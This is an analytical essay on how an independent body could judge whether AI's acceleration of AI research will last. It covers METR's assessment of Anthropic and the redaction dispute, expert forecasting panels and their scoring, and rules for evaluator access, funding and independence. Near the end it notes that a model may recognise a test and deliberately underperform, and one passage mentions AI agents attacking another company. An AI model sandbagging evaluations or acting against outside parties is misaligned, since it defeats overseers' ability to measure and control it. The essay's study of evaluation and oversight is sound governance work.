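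Whether the pace can stay high depends partly on whether AI keeps getting better at research. Economists often model research as work that becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. Suppose a company must double its research effort every year just to keep its methods improving at a steady rate. AI then doubles the effort once more, but never gets any better at helping. The rate of improvement doubles at first. After t years, as a multiple of the old rate, it is

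1 / (1 − ½ × 2^(−t)).

This gives 1.33 after one year and 1.14 after two. The company keeps its discoveries, but the faster pace fades. To keep its methods improving at twice the old rate, it would have to quadruple its research effort every year instead of doubling it. AI would have to make researchers twice as effective in the first year, four times in the second and eight times in the third.

The figures are invented, but they show why we could correctly attribute the speed-up to AI and still not know how long it will last. The best evidence that it could continue would be a steady rise in how much each new model contributes to research. The Slack polls and the signs of more autonomous work suggest such a rise, but neither is strong evidence. METR could measure the change directly by repeating the study in a year.

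METR's list of bottlenecks also leaves out money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and KSL described the offering as possibly the largest ever. A company could use new capital to buy more compute for experiments and agents, but it might have to cut back if investors lost interest, which technical data would not reveal.

### The dispute over the August risk report

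METR also reviewed Anthropic's public statements about its pace of progress. In August Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which addressed whether AI had doubled that pace. Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling as a warning that calls for stronger precautions. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged into its production software. The company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

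Anthropic showed METR a private version that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

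A later, better estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. But under a rule with a threshold of exactly two, that tiny difference can decide whether the answer is yes or no, and the public version presented Anthropic's answer as clearer than the company believed it to be.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare before the danger becomes serious. If the models had crossed it and Anthropic failed to recognise this, the company lost some of that time.

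According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was Cotra's personal reading of the assessment and the policy. By then the investigators had three more months of data and the newest unreleased models, so this view does not contradict the more cautious finding about July.

### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

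METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but because the evidence is ambiguous, someone seeing it for the first time might also be less convinced than METR was.

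McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. McCandlish called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still reviewing it. McCandlish also said that METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions, and that many of them matched McCandlish's own.

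The argument about helping competitors is reasonable, and it points to a difficulty for any body judging how long a gain will last. A company can publish the size of a speed-up without revealing much, but judging whether the speed-up will continue requires knowing its cause, which a competitor could use to copy it. The public can therefore expect more evidence about the size of a gain than about how long it will last.

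An earlier review had raised no such problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they probably had far fewer secrets to reveal.

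Outsiders mostly accepted METR's main finding but disagreed about what should happen next. Brinsa objected that the public was given a conclusion without the evidence for it. thezvi also would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could let people see the hidden evidence without needing the company's consent, and without necessarily giving it to competitors.

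Others used the findings to predict when AI would take over research altogether. Todd extended Anthropic's data on the automation of its research and predicted that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd's forecast goes well beyond what METR concluded and rests on the assumption that the remaining tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones. But in METR's tests of public models later in November, AI still did much worse at research that required judgement.

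McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Kaplan's figures on loss and compute, published in December, are weak evidence of how much of the faster pace came from AI. Anthropic could test that more directly by giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing their progress over several months.

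## What expert panels can add

Until someone runs such an experiment, a body judging whether fast AI progress will last would have to rely partly on informed opinion. Experts can consider factors that no data series yet measures, such as how much further a new training method can improve. They can also all be wrong in the same direction, as Chile's committees were. In structured elicitation, an organiser collects numerical forecasts under fixed rules and checks them later, which at least exposes such errors.

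### Choosing people and wording questions

An organiser first has to decide who counts as an expert, for example by requiring minimum qualifications. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Nearly all of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and 85% had produced three or more substantial works. About 4% worked at frontier AI companies.

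Another option is to invite the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) did this for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, but the people who accepted differed from those invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct these imbalances hardly changed the results, but it cannot supply knowledge the panel lacks, such as what a company's unreleased models can do.

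A forecast can be checked later only if its question has a defined event, a deadline and a source for the answer. Even then, events can fall just outside the definition. In mid-2026 a panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

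The form of a question also affects the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an earlier survey on human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 10 to 15 years.

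### Combining and scoring the answers

Suppose a panel forecasts whether an AI index will gain at least 25 points next year, and its three members answer 20%, 40% and 90%. The organiser could take the median, take the average, or give more weight to members with better records.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the three members have averaged 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in the past. If each member's weight is one divided by that average, the weights are 3.3, 5 and 10, and the combined forecast is

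(3.3 × 20% + 5 × 40% + 10 × 90%) / 18.3 = 64%.

| Method | Combined forecast | Score if the index gains 25 points | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Weighted by past accuracy | 64% | 0.13 | 0.40 |

The weighted forecast does best if the index rises that far and worst if it does not, so a single outcome is little evidence of which method is better. The median is the least sensitive to extreme answers, and would still be 40% if the most confident member had answered 50%.

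The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting it, but 0.30 by reporting 100%.

Weighting members' forecasts by their past accuracy helps only if accuracy on old questions carries over to new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022. Experts were about as accurate overall as superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. The institute expects questions that resolve by 2030 to help show how short-run accuracy relates to longer-run accuracy, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. For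 now, a body would have little basis for giving some members much more weight than others on a question about the 2030s.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest regular exercise of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

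Panelists answer five or six questions roughly every month. For uncertain quantities, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, and superforecasters spent 90.

The published figures are usually medians, which can hide a lot of disagreement. A planner who sees only the median might think a divided panel is confident. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%.

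In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about the long-run pace of AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

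Experts in the same survey forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's old rate. But the median expert gave only an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which implies a doubling only about every two and a half to three years after 2026.

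Together, the two medians imply that progress would slow sharply after 2026. The experts may have believed this, or they may have answered the questions separately without noticing the implication. The two medians may also come from different people. An organiser could find out by showing each panelist the growth rate their answers imply and letting them revise.

The survey also included a question about what would enable or block AGI by 2040. Panelists' written reasons in earlier surveys give some idea of what they think could slow AI. One expert was torn between expecting developers to run out of good training data and thinking that people overrate the uniqueness of human intelligence. In late 2025, some panelists attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. That disagreement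 bears directly on how long the spending can last, and test scores alone cannot settle it.

### How the near-term forecasts fared

The panel has repeatedly predicted that AI would reach a given level later than it did. The table compares some of its median expert forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
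| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test | 2030 | Rough parity by July 2026 |
| Best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

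The experts' clearest miss was on programming. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The expert forecast amounted to about two problems, three fewer than the model solved. If the problems were equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more only about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation.

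The time-horizon forecast had almost come true before the survey closed. It may be hard to score exactly, because METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its task suite has relatively few tasks the newest models cannot do. If METR measures later models on different tasks, the institute will have to decide whether the new figures can be used to score the original forecast.

ForecastBench is harder to interpret. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, discusses a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's estimate now looks much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports several systems whose accuracy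 was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. But matching superforecasters is easier than beating them. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but its objections are still relevant. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that panelists who expected an early AI win often doubted that it would mean much. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which favour a machine that can process a lot of information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that human forecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and that teams consistently outperform individuals in randomised trials. An independent body could also benefit from discussion, provided its members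 submitted forecasts beforehand so that it could check whether discussion had spread one person's mistake.

In mathematics, the experts expected rapid progress but still underestimated it. The FrontierMath score comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The Millennium Prize forecast gave a 60% chance by 2040, which is consistent with an event in 2026, so it was not wrong in the same sense. If the institute accepts the proof as an answer to its question, the median forecast will score 0.16. The most sceptical quarter of experts, who gave 30% or less, will score at least 0.49, and the most optimistic quarter, who gave 81% or more, will score at most 0.04.

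These results concern technical ability and do not show that the panel underestimates everything. Some errors also come from the information panelists receive. For example, the institute told them that AI assisted about 2% of American work hours in 2024, but a later version of the source implied about 4%. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* lists the experts' forecast for 2025 as 4%, so that forecast may have been out of date when they made it.

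A different group did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined forecasts from 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had at most a few years' experience working in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of AI research, but they underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points and overestimated the score on a coding test by seven.

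They were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised total of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The groups answered different questions, so their errors are not directly comparable. But people who follow AI closely may predict next year's test scores well without being any better at predicting AI's effects. Within the group, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

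### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's most widely quoted result came from a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The institute first reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

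Bouchard objected that the slow scenario already assumed a lot of progress. Panelists had no option in which AI stagnated, and calling an ambitious outcome "slow" could push all their estimates upwards. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP researcher, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Murphy also said that other LEAP questions covered a wider range and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy accepted that framing matters and said the institute was testing its effects.

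Later progress has weakened the claim that the slow scenario was too ambitious, at least for software. By May 2026, Claude Mythos could succeed half the time on METR tasks that take people about 16 hours, though real freelance work is often messier. But the missing option would still matter to a body judging whether gains will last, because if AI progress fell back to its old pace or stopped, panelists would have to put that outcome in the same category as steady improvement.

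titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, identified a separate problem. The survey had not asked for the probability of rapid progress. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Suppose a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected share is

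0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

A correct answer to the survey's question would therefore be 36%, even though the forecaster's probability of rapid progress was 23%. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others misread it.

The institute corrected its wording. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, defended asking about the panel's future opinion. Karger argued that the institute can score the answers, and that even a stubborn panelist may accurately report what others will think. Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the work remained valid, but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that the institute could score.

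### What economists disagree about

The scenarios are more useful for finding out why forecasters disagree. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the probability of each scenario and to forecast economic outcomes under each one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), 401 of the 560 respondents came from the general public. The rest were 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 superforecasters.

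Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, somewhat above official projections. If progress were rapid, they expected growth to be 3.5% and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

This design can separate disagreement about the economic effects of rapid AI progress from disagreement about how likely it is. Suppose two economists both see a 30% chance of rapid progress and expect growth of 2% without it. If one expects 3% growth under rapid progress and the other 6%, their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.2%. Now suppose they agree that rapid progress would bring 4% growth, but one gives it a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their forecasts are then 2.4% and 2.8%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreements about long-run outcomes came mainly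 from beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than the pace of progress.

Even so, the survey may understate how much durability matters. Its scenarios describe AI in 2030, while some of the economic forecasts extend to 2050. If two economists agreed about 2030 but disagreed about whether fast progress would continue through the following decade, the method would count this as a disagreement about economic effects.

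### Where a panel would help

A panel can probably contribute most by answering conditional questions. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts are more useful to decision-makers when they show how outcomes change under different choices or conditions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much Americans would report losing to cybercrime in 2031. The median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under rapid progress, more than twice the recent rate. Governments can use such figures to plan for both cases while the pace of AI progress is still uncertain.

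A panel can also judge how likely different explanations are when the data can't yet distinguish between them. After a sudden jump in an index, it could ask experts to divide 100% probability among a measurement error, a one-time step, a temporary burst and a lasting change of pace. Their answers would be weaker evidence than an investigation inside a company, but they could show which explanation most needs investigating.

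Panels are less reliable at noticing change. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. On a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, the average expert's expectation rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. That may have been a reasonable response to the evidence, but AI results were already exceeding the panel's benchmark forecasts. A body could poll its members within days of a major result instead of waiting for the next scheduled survey.

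A more varied panel might not correct errors that its members share. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected an 80% time horizon of between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, and no way of combining their medians would have given five hours. A body could publish a simple extrapolation of the trend beside each panel forecast and score both. If the experts did not beat the extrapolation over many questions, readers would have little reason to prefer their judgement on that subject.

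The essay *METR Time Horizons* contains a prediction that comes close to being a useful test. It expects growth in time horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute. This gives a date and a cause, but a panel would also need to define how much slower the growth must be. The following questions are illustrations of how a panel could test whether a speed-up is lasting:

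- **By how many points will the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028?** At the pace of 2024 and 2025, the answer would be about 31. A doubled pace would give 62 if it lasted both years, but about 47 if it ended after one. Epoch AI would have to calculate both scores with the same version of the index.
- **If the leading company's training compute less than doubles in 2028, will its best model gain at least 25 points that year?** The panel would answer the same question for a year in which compute grows at least fourfold. Answers of 15% and 65% would suggest that experts think the pace depends on compute, while 60% and 65% would suggest that they do not. At most one of the two forecasts could be scored.
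- **If METR repeats its study of Anthropic in October 2027, will it find that the company's models improved at least 1.9 times as fast over the previous year as they did before October 2025?** A yes would show that the faster pace had lasted a second year. The organiser would have to cancel the question if no study took place, and decide in advance what to do if Anthropic redacted the answer.

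## The safeguards such a body would need

Nobody could score that last question unless Anthropic invited METR back and let it publish the answer. A standing body would need firmer arrangements, because companies can quickly narrow voluntary ones. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI, and in November the company announced agreements with four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they speak to.

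The closest models for its rules are those that govern AI safety evaluations, many of which are only months old.

### Appointment and terms of office

A company that picks its own assessor can pick a friendly one. CNA reports that experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, because both choose who reviews them. Anthropic has published sensible criteria for evaluators, but it also decides who meets them. Under these criteria, evaluators should be experts in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

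If a government made the appointments instead, it could choose its own allies. Chile's fiscal council guards against this with staggered terms, but how well they work depends on the number of members and the length of their terms. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat falls vacant each year, a government in office for four years fills four of the five seats. With nine members and nine-year terms, it fills only four of nine. But members' knowledge of AI goes out of date during long terms. A member finishing a nine-year term in 2026 would have joined in 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model.

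Members may also hope for a job or a contract at a company they assess. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. A body could ban its members from holding AI shares and make them wait a year or two before joining an AI company. A commenter on the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* defends the movement of staff between evaluators and AI companies, arguing that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also exchange staff with the firms they oversee, and that critics should judge evaluators by their decisions instead of their connections. These are fair reasons to hire former company staff, but weaker reasons to let members negotiate a job with a company while they assess it. A waiting period would make recruitment harder, though, and Business Standard's *What is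 METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR already struggles to hire enough researchers.

### Money and free computing

METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million over the six months to August 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026, including a new programme of regular risk assessments. A body judging the pace of AI would probably need a budget of at least that much, which is several times that of Chile's fiscal council.

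AI companies also give METR free use of their models, and a company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report. METR's conflict-of-interest policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Disclosure lets readers know about the dependence but doesn't remove it. A body with enough money could buy its own computing.

Paying would not remove the separate risk of using a developer's own models to help analyse its data, as METR did at Anthropic. If those models made systematic mistakes or favoured their developer, the errors could affect the verdict. A competitor's model would provide an independent check, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to let its secrets pass through a competitor's servers. The body could instead run an openly available model on its own machines and have people check a sample of the results, though this would be slower.

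Every source of funding has some drawback. A government can cut the body's budget, and a finding of fast AI progress may look suspect if it was funded by donors who worry about such progress. A levy on AI companies, fixed by law for several years at a time, would make it harder for a company or a minister to threaten the body's funding.

### Access, and what to do with it

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

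Outside investigators can be severely short of time. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. OpenAI initially gave them two days on site, and eventually six. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

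On 14 October METR published its approach to risk assessment. CNA reports that METR wants companies to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. In its proposal for testing unreleased models, METR also asked for roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have.

OpenAI's November agreements fall short of this. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded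 evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Informal sources could matter a lot for a verdict on pace, because an engineer's complaint that the spare chips have run out might be a better guide to next year than a prepared briefing.

Good access still has to produce evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) offer policymakers three questions: what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Suppose a company claims that AI has doubled its pace of progress, and shows evaluators that its engineers now produce twice as much code. That evidence doesn't match the claim about capability, because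 a company can write more code without building better models any sooner.

A body could avoid some of these mismatches by deciding what it needs before it arrives. To judge durability, it would want test scores for unreleased models with the dates their training ended, monthly figures on computing power used, and old models it could retest. It would need these in the same form from every major company.

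Contracts can provide all of this, but legal duties last longer because a company can decline to renew a contract. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has defined four levels of assurance for audits of frontier AI. It argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says such access is becoming a legal obligation, and notes that AVERI endorsed SB 315, which has since become law in Illinois.

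A body that holds several companies' secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Tight compartments also make it harder to compare companies, because researchers cannot discuss one company's data with colleagues working on another.

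### Who may redact, and what the body may say about it

The agreements that assessors have signed so far differ widely in how much control they leave to the company.

| Agreement | The company's power | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of part of Anthropic's risk report | Veto publication or redact anything | Whether Anthropic made redactions |
| METR's study of the pace at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether it did, and whether findings depend heavily on what it removed |
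| METR as embedded evaluator at Anthropic | Narrow redactions, no veto | Its objections to a redaction, but not the hidden content |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". Under another of the pilot's terms, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm. This rule could cause trouble in a study of pace, because much of the evidence about how far AI speeds up research comes from interviews, and the company would often decide whether readers could see it.

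An assessor that needs companies to invite it back may also hesitate to use its formal rights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which companies could leave silently. METR acknowledges that it set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims, and that its relationships with the companies influenced the process.

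If the body and a company disagreed over a redaction, both could put their case to an independent referee with clearance to see the passage, who would decide within a fixed time. Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, and publishing the evidence then would let outsiders check the body's verdict. Companies would probably resist both ideas, and a referee would add weeks to each report.

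In the meantime, the body could publish two estimates. It might put the chance that a faster pace will last another year at 70% based on all the evidence, but at 50% based on the public evidence alone. Readers would then know how much the first estimate depended on evidence they couldn't check. Sometimes the gap between the two figures could itself reveal confidential information, since a large gap would suggest that the company had found a powerful new method.

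### Methods fixed in advance, and changes in the open

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data. Someone who wanted progress to look normal or alarming could therefore find a defensible method for either. A body could limit this freedom by publishing its choices before the data arrive: the version of the index, the baseline period, which models count, and whether models are dated by the end of training or by release. It would also state how confident it must be before it announces a change of pace.

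Fixed methods are a problem because tests of AI stop being useful within a year or two. When the body replaces its tests, it could run the old and new ones together for a year. Suppose the best models gain 20 points on the old tests and 26 on the new ones in that year. The extra six points come from the change of tests, and the body should not count them as faster progress. If something unexpected made the planned analysis useless, the body could depart from the plan and still publish what the planned analysis would have shown.

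METR used a good method of publishing revisions when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original. It also judged the level of risk separately from Anthropic's evidence for it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original case alone.

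A body that revises its estimates every few months will sometimes look indecisive, and companies will quote whichever version suits them. Hiding the old versions would be worse, because then nobody could measure how reliable its first estimates usually are.

Members will also disagree, as METR's investigators did at Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Suppose four members of a seven-member body put the chance that a faster pace will last at 60%, and three put it at 15%. The median is 60% and the average is 41%, but readers couldn't tell from either figure that the members fall into two camps. Signed dissents would show what divides them, but would also show lobbyists whom to pressure, so a body might publish the arguments without names, as Chile now does.

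### Keeping the measurement apart from the decision

Anthropic judges for itself whether its models have crossed its early-warning threshold, and METR found the company's August conclusion open to doubt. When a measurement falls close to a threshold, a company that would be burdened by crossing it has a reason to prefer the lower reading, even if it is acting in good faith.

A public body that both estimated the pace of capability gains and imposed restrictions might skew its estimate to avoid a fight with the industry, or to justify a restriction it already wanted. A body that only measures can report that the pace has probably doubled and leave others to decide what to do.

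Such a body's findings might have no effect. *Evaluating AI capabilities*, from the campaign group Torchbearer Community, summarises an argument by the group's co-founder Gabriel Alfour that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone is required to act on them. A law could require the government or the company to respond in writing within, say, 30 days, and to give reasons if it does nothing, much as Britain's government must if it rejects the official fiscal forecast. This would stop a government from quietly ignoring a finding, though it could still give bad reasons.

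### How a measure loses its value

Once important decisions depend on a measure, people start trying to improve the measure instead of the thing it stands for. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar apply it to AI leaderboards, which they think encourage developers to pick flattering results and train for the test.

Suppose a model's score is S = C + d, where C is its real capability and d is everything that changes the score without changing the capability, such as practice on similar questions. The measured gain between two models is

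S₂ − S₁ = (C₂ − C₁) + (d₂ − d₁).

If companies prepare for tests as much as they always have, preparation inflates every score by the same amount and the trend is still accurate. An official verdict could change how much they prepare. A company seeking investors would want the inflation to grow so that its progress looked faster, while one close to a legal limit on the rate of progress would want it to shrink.

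Hiding a faster pace gets harder over time. If the limit is 22.5 points a year and a company actually gains 30, it must hide 7.5 points after the first year, 15 after the second and 22.5 after the third. By then its customers would probably notice that its models were much better than their scores. A model may also distort its own results by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly on it.

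Secret tests stop developers from practising on the exact questions. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The evaluator must also be unable to copy the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that effective evaluation needs protection for both sides. But outsiders cannot easily criticise secret questions, so a badly designed test could stay in use for years. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would let outsiders check it, though only late.

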